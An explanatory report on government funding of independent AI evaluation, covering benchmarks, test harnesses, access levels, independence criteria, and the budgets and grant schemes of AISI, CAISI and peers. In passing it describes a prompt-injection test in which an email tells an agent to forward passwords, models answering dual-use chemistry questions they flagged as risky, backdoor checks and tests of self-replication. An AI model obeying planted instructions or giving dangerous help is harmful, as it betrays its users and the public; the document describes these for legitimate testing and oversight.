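# Public funding of independent tools for evaluating AI systems

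## AI evaluation tools and the public bodies that fund them

An AI evaluation is an empirical test of what an AI model or system can do, how it behaves and what risks it poses. Developers, the companies that build and train AI models, run such tests on their own products. Since 2023 several governments have also paid for tests that do not rely on the developers. They fund evaluation tools, which are the software, data and facilities used to run and score tests, and the specialists who do the testing, who work in government institutes, universities, non-profits and private firms. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who set up the first of the government institutes, argued in 2023 that AI companies could not "mark their own homework". Public funding does not by itself make a test independent, because the developer still controls the model and the government has its own interests.

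### From a task to a score

In October 2026 Scale AI, a US company that builds testing infrastructure, published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts curated 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. The questions concern "dual-use" chemistry, where the same knowledge can be used for good or dangerous purposes.

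To run a benchmark, an evaluator needs a test harness, which is software that gives each task to the model, records what the model does and scores the result. The harness gives each model the same wording, settings and number of attempts, and its log lets a second evaluator check what happened. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes a harness called Inspect that outside researchers can use and build on.

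Scoring is easy when a question has one right answer, because the harness can compare the reply with the answer key. When the reply is a page of free text, either a human expert or an automated judge (an AI model that scores another model's answers) has to read it. Human experts are slow and expensive. Automated judges make large tests affordable, but they are less reliable in some languages than in others. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that automated judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in an international test of AI agents in July 2025.

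Scale tested about 30 models on DualChem. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. A model that scores well is more useful to chemists but also to people who want to cause harm, so Scale also compared the models' assessments of danger with the experts'. The two often differed. Even when models identified a question as potentially dual-use, they usually answered it, and Scale found no sign that they refused more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

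Such scores are weaker evidence of real-world danger than they seem, because a model's correct answer does not establish that a novice could act on it. Evaluators use the term "uplift" for the help that a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. Methods for measuring uplift are still under discussion. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, asked for public comment on the draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

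Scale kept the DualChem data secret. Developers train models on text from the internet, and if that text includes the test questions, a good score may reflect memory more than ability. Test material that evaluators withhold for this reason is called held-out data. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes.

Written questions do not suit every system, so evaluators also use testbeds, which are physical or virtual facilities for testing systems under controlled, repeatable conditions. An example would be a sealed-off copy of a company's computer network in which an AI agent tries to break into the machines. The word also covers programmes that offer a shared setting for comparing models. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST started one in July 2026, with quantum science, genomics and public safety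 as its first areas. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST provides exclusive data for grading the models. The programme therefore combines a testbed with held-out data.

### Safety, security and trustworthiness

People often use these three words interchangeably, though they call for different tests. Trustworthiness is the broadest. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework that the agency is now revising, a trustworthy system has seven characteristics. They are:

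- validity and reliability: the system does its intended job, and does it consistently
- safety: it does not endanger people
- security and resilience: it withstands attacks and recovers from failures
- accountability and transparency: somebody answers for it, and information about it is available
- explainability and interpretability: people can find out how it reached a result and what the result means
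- protection of privacy
- fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias under control

Safety and security are thus two entries on a longer list.

A safety test checks whether a system could harm people. Evaluators might send a model dangerous requests in several languages and check whether the replies contain usable instructions. The international network of government institutes did this in February 2025, and some of the Kiswahili replies gave partial harmful instructions despite a disclaimer. A security test checks whether an attacker can turn the system against its owner. An evaluator could give an AI agent access to a mailbox, send it an email containing a hidden instruction to forward passwords, and count how often the agent follows the instruction.

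AfroBench, a benchmark from the African research community Masakhane, is one example of a tool for evaluating trustworthiness in the wider sense. It compares model performance across 64 African languages, which bears on reliability and fairness because a model that works well in English may serve Hausa speakers badly. These qualities are hard to measure, however. The researchers adapted many of the tasks from English datasets, so a low score might reflect a weakness in the model or a problem with the adaptation.

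When British ministers added "Security" to AISI's name in 2025, they meant dangers such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. In British usage, a test of whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent is therefore a security test, although it fits more naturally under safety in NIST's headings.

### Who runs the test, and what they can see

The developer of a model knows it best and can test it long before anyone else, but also has reasons to choose flattering tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes how this can happen without falsified numbers, because whoever maintains a benchmark decides which abilities and kinds of failure it covers and when to retire items that have become unfavourable. The incentive is strongest where regulators and buyers rely on the scores, because more is at stake.

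A customer, such as a hospital choosing a system to summarise patient notes, tests for its own purpose. It knows the setting better than the developer does, but it usually sees only the finished product and has little reason to publish what it finds. A government department that tries out a chatbot before buying it is also a customer. A third-party evaluator is neither the developer nor the customer. Examples include AISI, when it tests a company's unreleased model, and a university group that publishes a benchmark.

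How much an evaluator can learn depends on its access to the model. With query access, sometimes called black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, much as an ordinary user does. With access to internals, or white-box access, the evaluator can also examine the model's numerical weights and its internal activity as it runs. Many arrangements fall in between. For example, a developer may let evaluators query a version with some safeguards switched off. According to a summary by Adan and colleagues, AEF-1, a 2025 standard for third-party evaluation, sets open-ended query access as the minimum and treats access to internals as the ideal.

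The access an evaluator needs depends on the question. Query access is enough to show whether a model answers a dangerous request, but it is a poor way to find out whether the model has knowledge that it refuses to reveal. Anyone with suitable hardware can examine the inner workings of open-weight models, because their developers release the weights for download. To examine other models this way, an evaluator needs the developer's consent.

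When evaluators get access to a model matters as much as how deep that access is. AISI gets access to some leading models before their public release. None of the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied documents access to a proprietary model's internals or to any model before release, so their evidence arrived after the developer had decided to release the model.

### Three conditions of independence

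Third-party evaluators can still depend on the companies whose models they test. The team behind Uhura, another Masakhane benchmark, used free credits from OpenAI to test its models, and several team members had ties to a model provider. Nothing suggests that this changed the results, but OpenAI could have withheld the credits the work relied on.

Adan and colleagues set out three conditions that they regard as necessary. The first is freedom of judgement and publication, which means that evaluators choose their methods, interpret the results and report them without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the resources. The second is the practical ability to run and repeat tests. The third is continuity, which requires an institution that lasts long enough to keep assessing systems as they change. Meeting one condition does not make up for missing another, since a group that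 is free to publish may still lose its computing resources, and a well-equipped laboratory may have signed away the right to publish.

The reference to whoever supplies the resources includes public funders, so a ministry that pays for an evaluation falls under the same suspicion as the company whose model is being tested.

Adan and colleagues coded each of the twelve projects by who controlled the design of the evaluation and who controlled the computing, data, money and model access it needed. The two projects whose teams controlled both were the only ones to reach what the researchers call high independence. One was a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda, which used about 20 hours of graphics-processor time under a philanthropic grant. The other was SAfriSenti, a South African project that ran on university hardware and some rented cloud computing with no outside funding. Teams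 that designed their own tests but depended on others for resources reached partial independence at most.

The sample is only twelve cases, and the result is partly circular, as the paper acknowledges, because its definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests. The finding that independence could cost so little is still informative. The paper's coding rule, which is also useful to funders, counts resources as the evaluator's own if the provider cannot withdraw them at will during the funded period. A grant therefore qualifies, while a company's credits qualify only in part. A fixed-term public grant would not qualify if officials could cancel it after an awkward finding.

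Projects most often lacked continuity. IrokoBench, a benchmark of African languages, relied on computing from five short-term sources. Kenya's government institute has continuity, with a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but the public record shows no dedicated computing. Its staff built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July 2025 agent tests, but according to the published reports, the institute that led the work ran them.

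### Why public money

The economic case for public funding starts from the fact that a good test benefits people who did not pay for it. Suppose a benchmark costs £1 million to build and reliable results are worth £200,000 to each of twenty organisations. Together they would gain £4 million, but none would pay the full cost alone, and each would prefer to wait for another to do so. Economists call such a benchmark a public good because one person's use does not reduce another's and it is hard to exclude people who have not paid.

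Esposito and Zhang turn this into a small model. A system's benchmark score, *s*, is its true quality, *q*, plus two errors:

*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*

*ξ* is systematic bias, for example from leaked questions. *ε* is random noise, and *B* is the benchmark's validity, or how well it distinguishes good systems from bad ones. When validity halves, the variance of the noise term quadruples. A planner acting for society would keep spending on better tests until the last pound brought only a pound of public benefit. A private producer captures only a fraction, *α*, of that benefit and so stops earlier. If *α* is one tenth, the producer stops when another pound would still bring £10 of public benefit.

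In the model, one payment is also not enough, because a question is informative only while its difficulty is close to what the best AI models can do. Once every AI model answers it correctly, it no longer separates them, and leaked questions lose their value sooner. Replacements have to be harder, and few people can write them. On micro1, a platform that hires professionals for AI training and evaluation work, pay premiums for the most difficult quarter of tasks were about 28 percentage points above those for the easiest quarter.

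The argument is sound, but it gives the direction of the shortfall and not its size, because *α* is an assumption and the pay data show that expertise is scarce without showing what valid tests are worth to the public. The argument also fits held-out data somewhat less well, because the owner of a secret benchmark can quite easily exclude non-payers by charging for each run. Everybody can share published results, though, so the case for public money is strongest where the findings are published.

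The opposing view is that developers should pay, because they earn the revenue from AI and create the risks that make testing necessary. On this view, taxpayers should not cover the cost, just as they should not cover the cost of a drug company's clinical trials. Esposito and Zhang do not rule this out, since they predict undersupply only in the absence of "public financing or coordinated industry investment". Their worry about developers shaping the tests is a stronger objection to direct payment than to a compulsory charge that a public body collects and spends, because developers can fund a test without controlling it. At least one developer, OpenAI, has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

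### The public bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after release and has more than 100 technical staff. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government created in April 2023, and was launched as the AI Safety Institute that November at an international summit at Bletchley Park. The government renamed it in February 2025. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved its parent department and moved the institute into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

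**United States.** The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Soon afterwards the centre became the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the name on its NIST web page. The abbreviation CAISI is still common, including in NIST's news items, and most of the centre's published work appeared under it. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified tests for national-security risks such as cyber-attacks and biological or chemical weapons.

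**European Union.** The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office in May 2024. CAISI depends on voluntary agreements, but the EU's AI Act gives the AI Office legal power to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute is part of Nanyang Technological University. It began in June 2022 as the Digital Trust Centre and took on its present role in May 2024. It works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. Singapore led the February 2025 language tests and ran the models for all ten languages on its own platform.

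At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes in an international network. Its ten members come from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They have published three joint testing exercises, dated November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and the US did not take part in the last one. In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with AISI as its coordinator.

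## Setting the budget

In 2023 the British government announced £100 million in start-up money for the Frontier AI Taskforce, the team that became AISI. In June 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives proposed $100 million a year for CAISI in a draft bill, in a year when Congress had given it at most $10 million. Unlike the two House members, the British government controlled the budget the money would come from.

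Public money for evaluation can pass through four stages. A government announces a sum, sometimes before any legislature has voted on it. In the United States, Congress may then authorise it by passing a law that sets up or continues a programme and names the amount Congress may later provide. An appropriation is a separate law that lets the agency draw on the Treasury. Spending comes last, and US agencies usually measure it by obligations, the sums they have legally committed to contracts, grants and salaries. Britain has no equivalent of authorisation. Ministers allocate money to departments, and Parliament votes on the departments' totals.

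Even an appropriation can be a poor guide to what an agency does in a given year. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows an appropriation of $51 million for AI in fiscal 2025 but obligations of only $38.2 million. For fiscal 2026, the agency planned to obligate $70 million against an appropriation of $56 million, because it could carry unspent money forward. The appropriation for fiscal 2026 was about 10% higher than the year before, but planned obligations were more than 80% higher.

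The table gives the main national sums as of December 2026. Some pay for evaluation alone and others for wider programmes that include it.

| Funder and recipient | Sum | Period | What it buys | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Frontier AI Taskforce | £100 million | Start-up money, 2023 | The team that became AISI | Announced |
| UK: AISI | About £66 million a year | Yearly | Staff, model testing and research | Allocated |
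| UK: AISI, extra money | £120 million | No period in press reports | Additional funding for the institute | Announced, October 2026 |
| US: NIST's work on AI | At least $55 million | Fiscal 2026 | Research and measurement science, including CAISI | Appropriated |
| US: CAISI | Up to $10 million of the $55 million | Fiscal 2026 | Model testing and standards work | Appropriated |
| US: Technology Modernization Fund loan to NIST | $10 million | From July 2024 | Evaluation tools, tests of models and safeguards | Transferred in full; $6.2 million obligated |
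| US: CAISI, president's request | $27 million | Fiscal 2027 | Current work, 34 more posts and twice as many published test reports | Requested |
| US: CAISI, House bill H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year | Fiscal 2027–2032 | The centre, under a new name | Authorisation proposed; passed committee |
| US: CAISI, Great American AI Act draft | $100 million a year | Fiscal 2027–2029 | The centre, plus oversight of developers and their auditors | Authorisation proposed in a draft |
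| EU: Testing and Experimentation Facilities | About €220 million | Five years from 2023 | Sites where companies try out AI products | Announced |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024–25 | The institute and its research | Announced |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million | From 2022 | Research on trust technologies | Announced |

### Making the sums comparable

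The simplest correction is to divide each sum by the number of years it covers. Canada's C$50 million comes to C$10 million a year, which puts its institute's annual funding closer to CAISI's than to AISI's. The EU's €220 million comes to €44 million a year, but much of it pays for services that help companies test their own products in farming, health care, manufacturing and cities. Singapore's S$50 million went to the Digital Trust Centre two years before the centre became the country's AI safety institute, so the money also covered research that had little to do with testing advanced models.

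This correction is not yet possible for the largest recent British sum, an extra £120 million for AISI. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* both report the sum, but neither gives the period it covers. If the government spends the money in one year, AISI's budget for that year will rise from £66 million to £186 million. If it spreads the money evenly over three years, the budget will be £106 million a year.

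The £120 million was part of a package of about £600 million that the government announced shortly before its budget of 28 October 2026. The title of HM Treasury's announcement, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), describes the package more accurately than some headlines, which attached the whole amount to AI security. The items that Reuters lists add up to £621 million, of which AISI receives about a fifth. Another £130 million goes to cyber defences, £60 million to a fund that invests in British robotics and manufacturing companies, £30 million to regional mayors and £18 million to a chip design academy. None of these other items is mainly about testing AI models, although £23 million for research on AI's economic impact may produce evidence that evaluators can use.

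Part of the package also mixes public and private money. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), a new laboratory for detecting biological threats is backed by "up to £300mn of government funding and company commitments". Reuters puts the government's contribution at £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic are offering up to £200 million in free model credits. Credits are worth less to a funder than the same sum in cash, because the companies set their price and the recipient cannot spend them on salaries.

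American totals need similar care. NIST's main research account rose by $392 million in fiscal 2026, according to the budget-tracking service Federal Budget IQ, but the increase came entirely from projects that members of Congress had chosen for particular places and institutions. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) separates these projects from the agency's laboratory programmes, which pay for its own scientists. Funding for the laboratory programmes fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million.

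### How CAISI's $15 million adds up

President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 spending act for NIST on 23 January 2026, as the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026) records. The fiscal year had begun almost four months earlier. A statement accompanying the act, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement science, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI, the centre that tests the most capable models. NIST's submission lists a slightly higher enacted AI total of $56 million.

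CAISI had a second source of money, the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that pays for agencies' technology projects and expects some or all of the money back. The fund's project page, *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*, lists a $10 million investment in NIST that began in July 2024. The money pays for building evaluation tools and testing models and their safeguards.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank usually known as IFP, combines the two sources into a baseline for fiscal 2026. It spreads the loan evenly over fiscal 2025 and 2026:

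$10 million + ($10 million ÷ 2) = $15 million

This is a reasonable estimate of CAISI's resources for the year, but both parts could be too high. The appropriation is a maximum, and the even split of the loan is an accounting convention. As of its latest entry, the fund had transferred the full $10 million to NIST, and NIST had obligated $6.2 million. The loan must also be repaid at least in part, so it will not fund the centre year after year.

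AISI and CAISI, the two best-known government evaluators, work on very different scales. At the exchange rate Reuters used in October 2026, AISI's £66 million is worth about $88 million, nearly six times CAISI's $15 million. This ratio does not measure the difference in testing, because the institutes have different duties and CAISI can draw on other NIST laboratories.

### What CAISI's assigned tasks would cost

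IFP built its budget for CAISI from the institution's tasks. A budget based on last year's figure can be badly wrong when an institution's duties are growing. IFP listed the duties that the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary had assigned to CAISI, and estimated the people, computing and outside work each would require. It also interviewed members of evaluation organisations and compared its staffing estimates with those of bodies such as AISI.

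IFP grouped the duties into four areas of work. For a fully equipped centre, it estimated:

- $3.5 million to bring AI expertise into government, for example by hiring researchers and running hackathons
- $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards
- $13.7 million to run evaluations and monitor progress in the US and abroad
- $10.2 million to share findings, take part in international standards work and coordinate with industry

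These add up to $52 million. IFP assumed a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplied this by 1.8 to cover benefits and other employment costs, which gives about $350,000 per person. If the $52 million is all for staff, as the method suggests, it pays for roughly 150 people.

IFP then added leadership and support staff, and 10% of staff costs for other overheads. On the resulting sum it added another 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. If *P* is the cost of all staff, the total is:

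*P* × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) ≈ 1.3 *P*

Each extra dollar of staff cost therefore raises the budget by about $1.30. IFP's total is $84 million a year, which implies a *P* of about $65 million, enough for about 185 people. About $7 million would go to contracts and grants, and just under $6 million to computing.

IFP also priced a smaller version of the centre at $26 million a year, the least it thinks would still contribute meaningfully to the Action Plan. The centre would test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, including help with weapons and cyber-attacks, and would check foreign models for hidden backdoors. It would also write baseline standards and hold meetings twice a year, but it would drop many secondary duties and have little capacity to work with intelligence agencies or foreign partners.

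At the $15 million baseline, CAISI was $11 million short of the minimum and $69 million short of the full budget. If the loan ran out and Congress kept the appropriation at $10 million, the gaps would grow to $16 million and $74 million.

### How far the estimate depends on its assumptions

Pay has the largest effect on the total. IFP applied one salary to everyone, which it acknowledges is too high for administrative staff and too low for senior researchers. NIST's budget submission lists 34 new posts for CAISI, and the scientists and engineers among them would earn $143,913 or $169,279. Applying the lower salary to everyone in IFP's model would reduce the total from $84 million to about $62 million, and applying the higher one would reduce it to about $73 million. IFP would reply that such salaries are too low to attract people from AI companies, and it argues that senior researchers should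 earn more than the ordinary federal maximum.

The model may also count some overheads twice. IFP took its multiplier of 1.8 from the ratio of NIST's internal operating costs to its salaries, and those costs probably include some of what the extra 10% is meant to cover. Without the extra 10%, the total would be about $76 million.

Other assumptions could make the estimate too low. IFP expects that evaluations can run for many years before they need major changes, so staff can move from building tests to running them. This is hard to reconcile with Esposito and Zhang's argument that a test stops being informative when models can answer all of it. If CAISI had to replace its tests every year or two, much of the $24.6 million for development would be a permanent cost.

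The computing share is also uncertain. IFP explains that evaluators must experiment with the software around a model to find out what the model can do at its best. Each attempt uses computing time. Doubling the share from 8% to 16% would add almost $6 million to the yearly budget.

Both scenarios also assign few staff to tests of general ability, because IFP judges that industry already does this well. This saves money but would make the government less independent, since it would rely on developers and their contractors for much of its knowledge of what models can do. IFP sees value in having CAISI run and review such tests, but the budget would fund little of this work.

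In its submission, NIST requests $16 million more for CAISI and 34 additional posts, which is about $472,000 per post once all are filled. IFP's full budget works out at a similar figure, about $454,000 per person, so its cost per person looks plausible. The two budgets divide the money differently, though. NIST sets aside only about a third of the increase for pay and benefits in the first year, and the rest for research contracts, equipment and other costs. It is harder to judge how many people are needed, because that depends on how many of the Action Plan's tasks the government really wants done, and those tasks are recommendations with no legal force.

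IFP also advocates for a larger CAISI. In April 2026, it and 25 other organisations signed a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, asking the House Appropriations Committee to raise NIST's AI funding (ARI, 2026). The evaluation organisations IFP interviewed know the costs first-hand, but some could benefit from contracts with a better-funded CAISI.

IFP's comparison with UK spending is less convincing. IFP calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it gave its evaluation centre the same share of the government budget as the UK does. But British public spending is roughly £1.3 trillion a year and US federal spending roughly $7 trillion, so scaling AISI's £66 million by those totals gives about $355 million. IFP probably used a narrower measure of British spending or a larger budget for AISI. The task-based estimate is a better basis for a budget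 because a legislator can examine each duty and decide whether to pay for it.

IFP suggests several ways to close the gap. Congress could raise the appropriation, or create a foundation to let companies and philanthropies support NIST's work. The administration could move money within NIST's research account or use a Commerce Department fund for one-off costs. A transfer within NIST would come at a difficult time, because for fiscal 2027 the president asked Congress to cut quantum research by $29.5 million, biotechnology by $20.4 million and basic measurement science by $52.9 million. AI was the only field at NIST with a proposed programme increase.

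### The $100 million that Congress has not provided

The June 2026 proposal for $100 million a year came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give CAISI a basis in law for three years and put it in charge of licensing independent verification organisations, private bodies that would audit AI developers. The sums for fiscal 2027, 2028 and 2029 are "authorized to be appropriated". Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the draft would "appropriate" the money, a common confusion. Rep. Trahan's office correctly used "authorized" in its summary.

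Even if Congress passed the draft unchanged, the appropriations committees would still have to include money for CAISI in a spending act each year. They could provide the full $100 million, $10 million or nothing. The draft would also let the centre charge fees and spend them without a further appropriation.

Authorisation still has some practical value. The executive branch created CAISI, and according to FedScoop, Congress has not formally authorised it. The centre has received appropriations anyway. A law would make it harder to abolish and would give its supporters a figure to cite when the spending committees meet. A low figure can hold funding down, however, because committees may treat it as the proper amount.

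A more modest bill has advanced further. In late June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for H.R. 9363, which would put the centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, less than both IFP's minimum and the president's request for 2027. Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but later withdrew the amendment. He conceded that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure and promised to work on it before the bill went further.

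The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that Obernolte and Trahan later introduced a separate bill based on one part of their draft. That part covers audits of large developers and the reports those developers must publish.

### The unfinished budget for fiscal 2027

The president's request would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $27 million. NIST plans to use $11 million of the increase for rapid testing of American and foreign systems and $5 million for research and published evaluations of leading models. It expects to publish eight test reports in 2027 with the increase and four without it, rising to twelve with it and five without it by 2029. The number of reports is useful for holding NIST to its plans, but it doesn't measure how thorough or independent the reports are.

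NIST officials Gates and Szakal gave slightly different figures in June 2026: a $17 million rise, to $28 million. The extra million probably comes from using a starting point that wasn't adjusted for inflation. NIST's AI budget would rise by $17 million from the $56 million enacted for 2026, but by $16 million after adjusting for inflation.

The House Appropriations Committee sent its version of the spending bill, *H.R. 8845* (2026), to the full House in May 2026. It would provide $725.4 million for NIST's laboratory programmes, according to Gates and Szakal. This is slightly below the president's request and $118.5 million below the 2026 level. This account funds CAISI, so any increase for the centre would compete with other research for a smaller total.

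The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion for all the departments and agencies in the bill. Its summary lists AI among the research fields the committee wants to support at NIST and two other science agencies.

Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026 without a final appropriations act for NIST. Congress passed a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies running, generally at the previous year's rate and without new activities. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, from the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, gives the resolution's expiry date as 11 December and describes funding levels as still unsettled. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), proposed in December,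 would extend the temporary funding to 19 March 2027. It contains full-year budgets for Congress, military construction and veterans' programmes, but not for the Commerce Department, which includes NIST.

Under such an extension, CAISI would be funded at roughly its 2026 rate for almost half of fiscal 2027. The 34 new posts would have to wait, and whatever remained of the Technology Modernization Fund loan would keep shrinking.

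## Choosing how the money reaches evaluators

A government can fund evaluation by hiring its own testers, giving grants, offering prizes, signing contracts or paying for a shared facility. Britain has tried most of these since 2023, often through AISI, which also funds outside researchers. The choice of method affects how soon a test is ready, who builds it and who may publish the results.

### Hiring the testers

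With an in-house institute, specialists apply for jobs instead of funding. At AISI they work for the government, and the institute decides what to test and what to publish.

This route is slow to start. The Frontier AI Taskforce, predecessor of the AI Security Institute (AISI), began in April 2023, but AISI did not report pre-release testing of models until February 2024. Twenty-three researchers had joined in the three months before that report, according to AISI's list of announcements.

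AISI's output then grew quickly. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 leading models, according to its director (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). It had also released several companion tools to Inspect and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find dozens of weaknesses in the safeguards that stop models from helping with biological weapons. In March 2026 it published tests of seven language models on two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that its own team had built to measure skill at long, multi-step attacks.

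Outside groups would struggle to match this, because much of it depended on developers' cooperation. That cooperation has a drawback, since an evaluator that writes papers with a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Beaumont also describes a partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications.

In-house staff can also judge whether other people's tests are any good, and AISI relied on them to do this for both its grants and its bounty.

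### Research grants

AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, opened in October 2024. In *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the government offered £4 million for a first phase of around 20 projects, with up to £200,000 for each, and promised £8.5 million in total over later phases.

The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) required each project's leader to work for an eligible British university, business, public body or civil society organisation. Foreign partners could join and receive up to 30% of the money. Winners own their intellectual property, but they must make every reasonable effort to share what they learn with the public and must release any software under an open-source licence. These terms are good for independence because the institute cannot keep a finished tool to itself.

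More than 300 applications arrived. Over 150 outside reviewers reduced them to 82, and an expert panel assessed those before the AI Security Institute (AISI) chose the final 20, according to its *Strengthening AI resilience*. The rules allowed some random selection at the first stage, in case reviewers could not separate so many proposals on merit. AISI announced the winners in April 2025, and the projects had 12 months to run.

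Judging by their titles, only about three of the 20 set out to test AI systems. One, at Oxford, covers the evaluation and certification of AI agents that operate computers. Another, at King's College London, evaluates how groups of AI agents cooperate, and a third assesses whether image models can work out where a photograph was taken. The rest include safety training for union members, a system for investigating AI accidents and a study of AI in judicial decisions. This mix is consistent with the scheme's aims, since AISI had asked for research on protecting society and explicitly contrasted it with testing models. But counting the whole £4 million as money for evaluation would give a figure several times too high.

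The Challenge Fund, which AISI launched in March 2025, was closer to the purpose. AISI asked for "tools, evaluations, and mitigations". *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* gives the fund's budget as £5 million. According to the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025), universities and non-profits anywhere in the world, but not companies, could apply for between £50,000 and £200,000. Applicants first sent a short proposal. If it passed, an AISI researcher helped them turn it into a full application. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page allows two to four weeks for the first decision, about two for the rewriting and up to four for the final decision, so a successful proposal could be funded in about ten weeks.

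The payment terms nearly undid this openness. AISI first planned to pay only when a project had finished, so a small non-profit with a six-month, £200,000 project would have had to cover the whole sum until then. After three months and more than a hundred applications, AISI switched to monthly payments in arrears, a change it explained in *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. The same non-profit would then need to cover only about £33,000 at a time. Payment timing matters more to newcomers than most of the eligibility rules do, because small groups, unlike large universities, often cannot cover their costs while they wait to be paid.

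The government had promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks. AISI does not appear to have published a list of them, so it is hard to tell how much of the £5 million went to evaluation, or what the public got for it.

### The Alignment Project and its mixed funders

AISI's largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, mostly funds research on making AI systems do what people intend, not tools for evaluating them. In *How to apply*, AISI asks for "mitigations", meaning ways to reduce risk. My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* lists benchmark design and evaluation among the programme's research areas, but none of the three projects AISI highlighted when it announced the winners is an evaluation tool. They concern a safer design for AI systems, the economics of incentives and a more predictable method of training.

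The programme is still worth a funder's attention because governments, charities and companies pay for it together. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million. By the time the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the first awards, the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also in the coalition. The programme received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and the coalition funded 60, with grants that normally ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

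The Alignment Project, which takes money from developers, has less firm publication terms than the Systemic Safety Grants had. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lets researchers keep their intellectual property but gives the project a free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. Whether researchers need approval to publish "will be determined on a case-by-case basis", depending on the funder, and AISI advised them to settle this before releasing results. This may never matter for a project on the theory of machine learning, but an evaluation of a model made by one of the funders would have no guarantee of the freedom to publish, which is the first condition Adan and colleagues set for independence.

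The selection process is better designed. The AISI researcher who helps an applicant improve a proposal does not sit on the panel that judges the final version, because people tend to favour work they helped write.

### Bounties and prizes

In November 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) offered a bounty for good new tests of dangerous autonomous behaviour, such as a model's ability to copy itself across the internet. The bounty was the most open of AISI's programmes because individuals could apply as well as organisations. AISI also wanted to buy or license agent scaffolds, the software around a model that lets it use tools and recover from mistakes.

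Entrants first submitted a design, which AISI's technical staff reviewed. Those who passed received £2,000 for computing and had until 15 March 2025 at the latest to build the task to run in Inspect. AISI expected to pay £100–200 for each hour of development, or £3,000–15,000 for a successful task, which implies roughly 30 to 75 hours of work. Entrants carried the risk that AISI would reject the finished task and not pay them in full.

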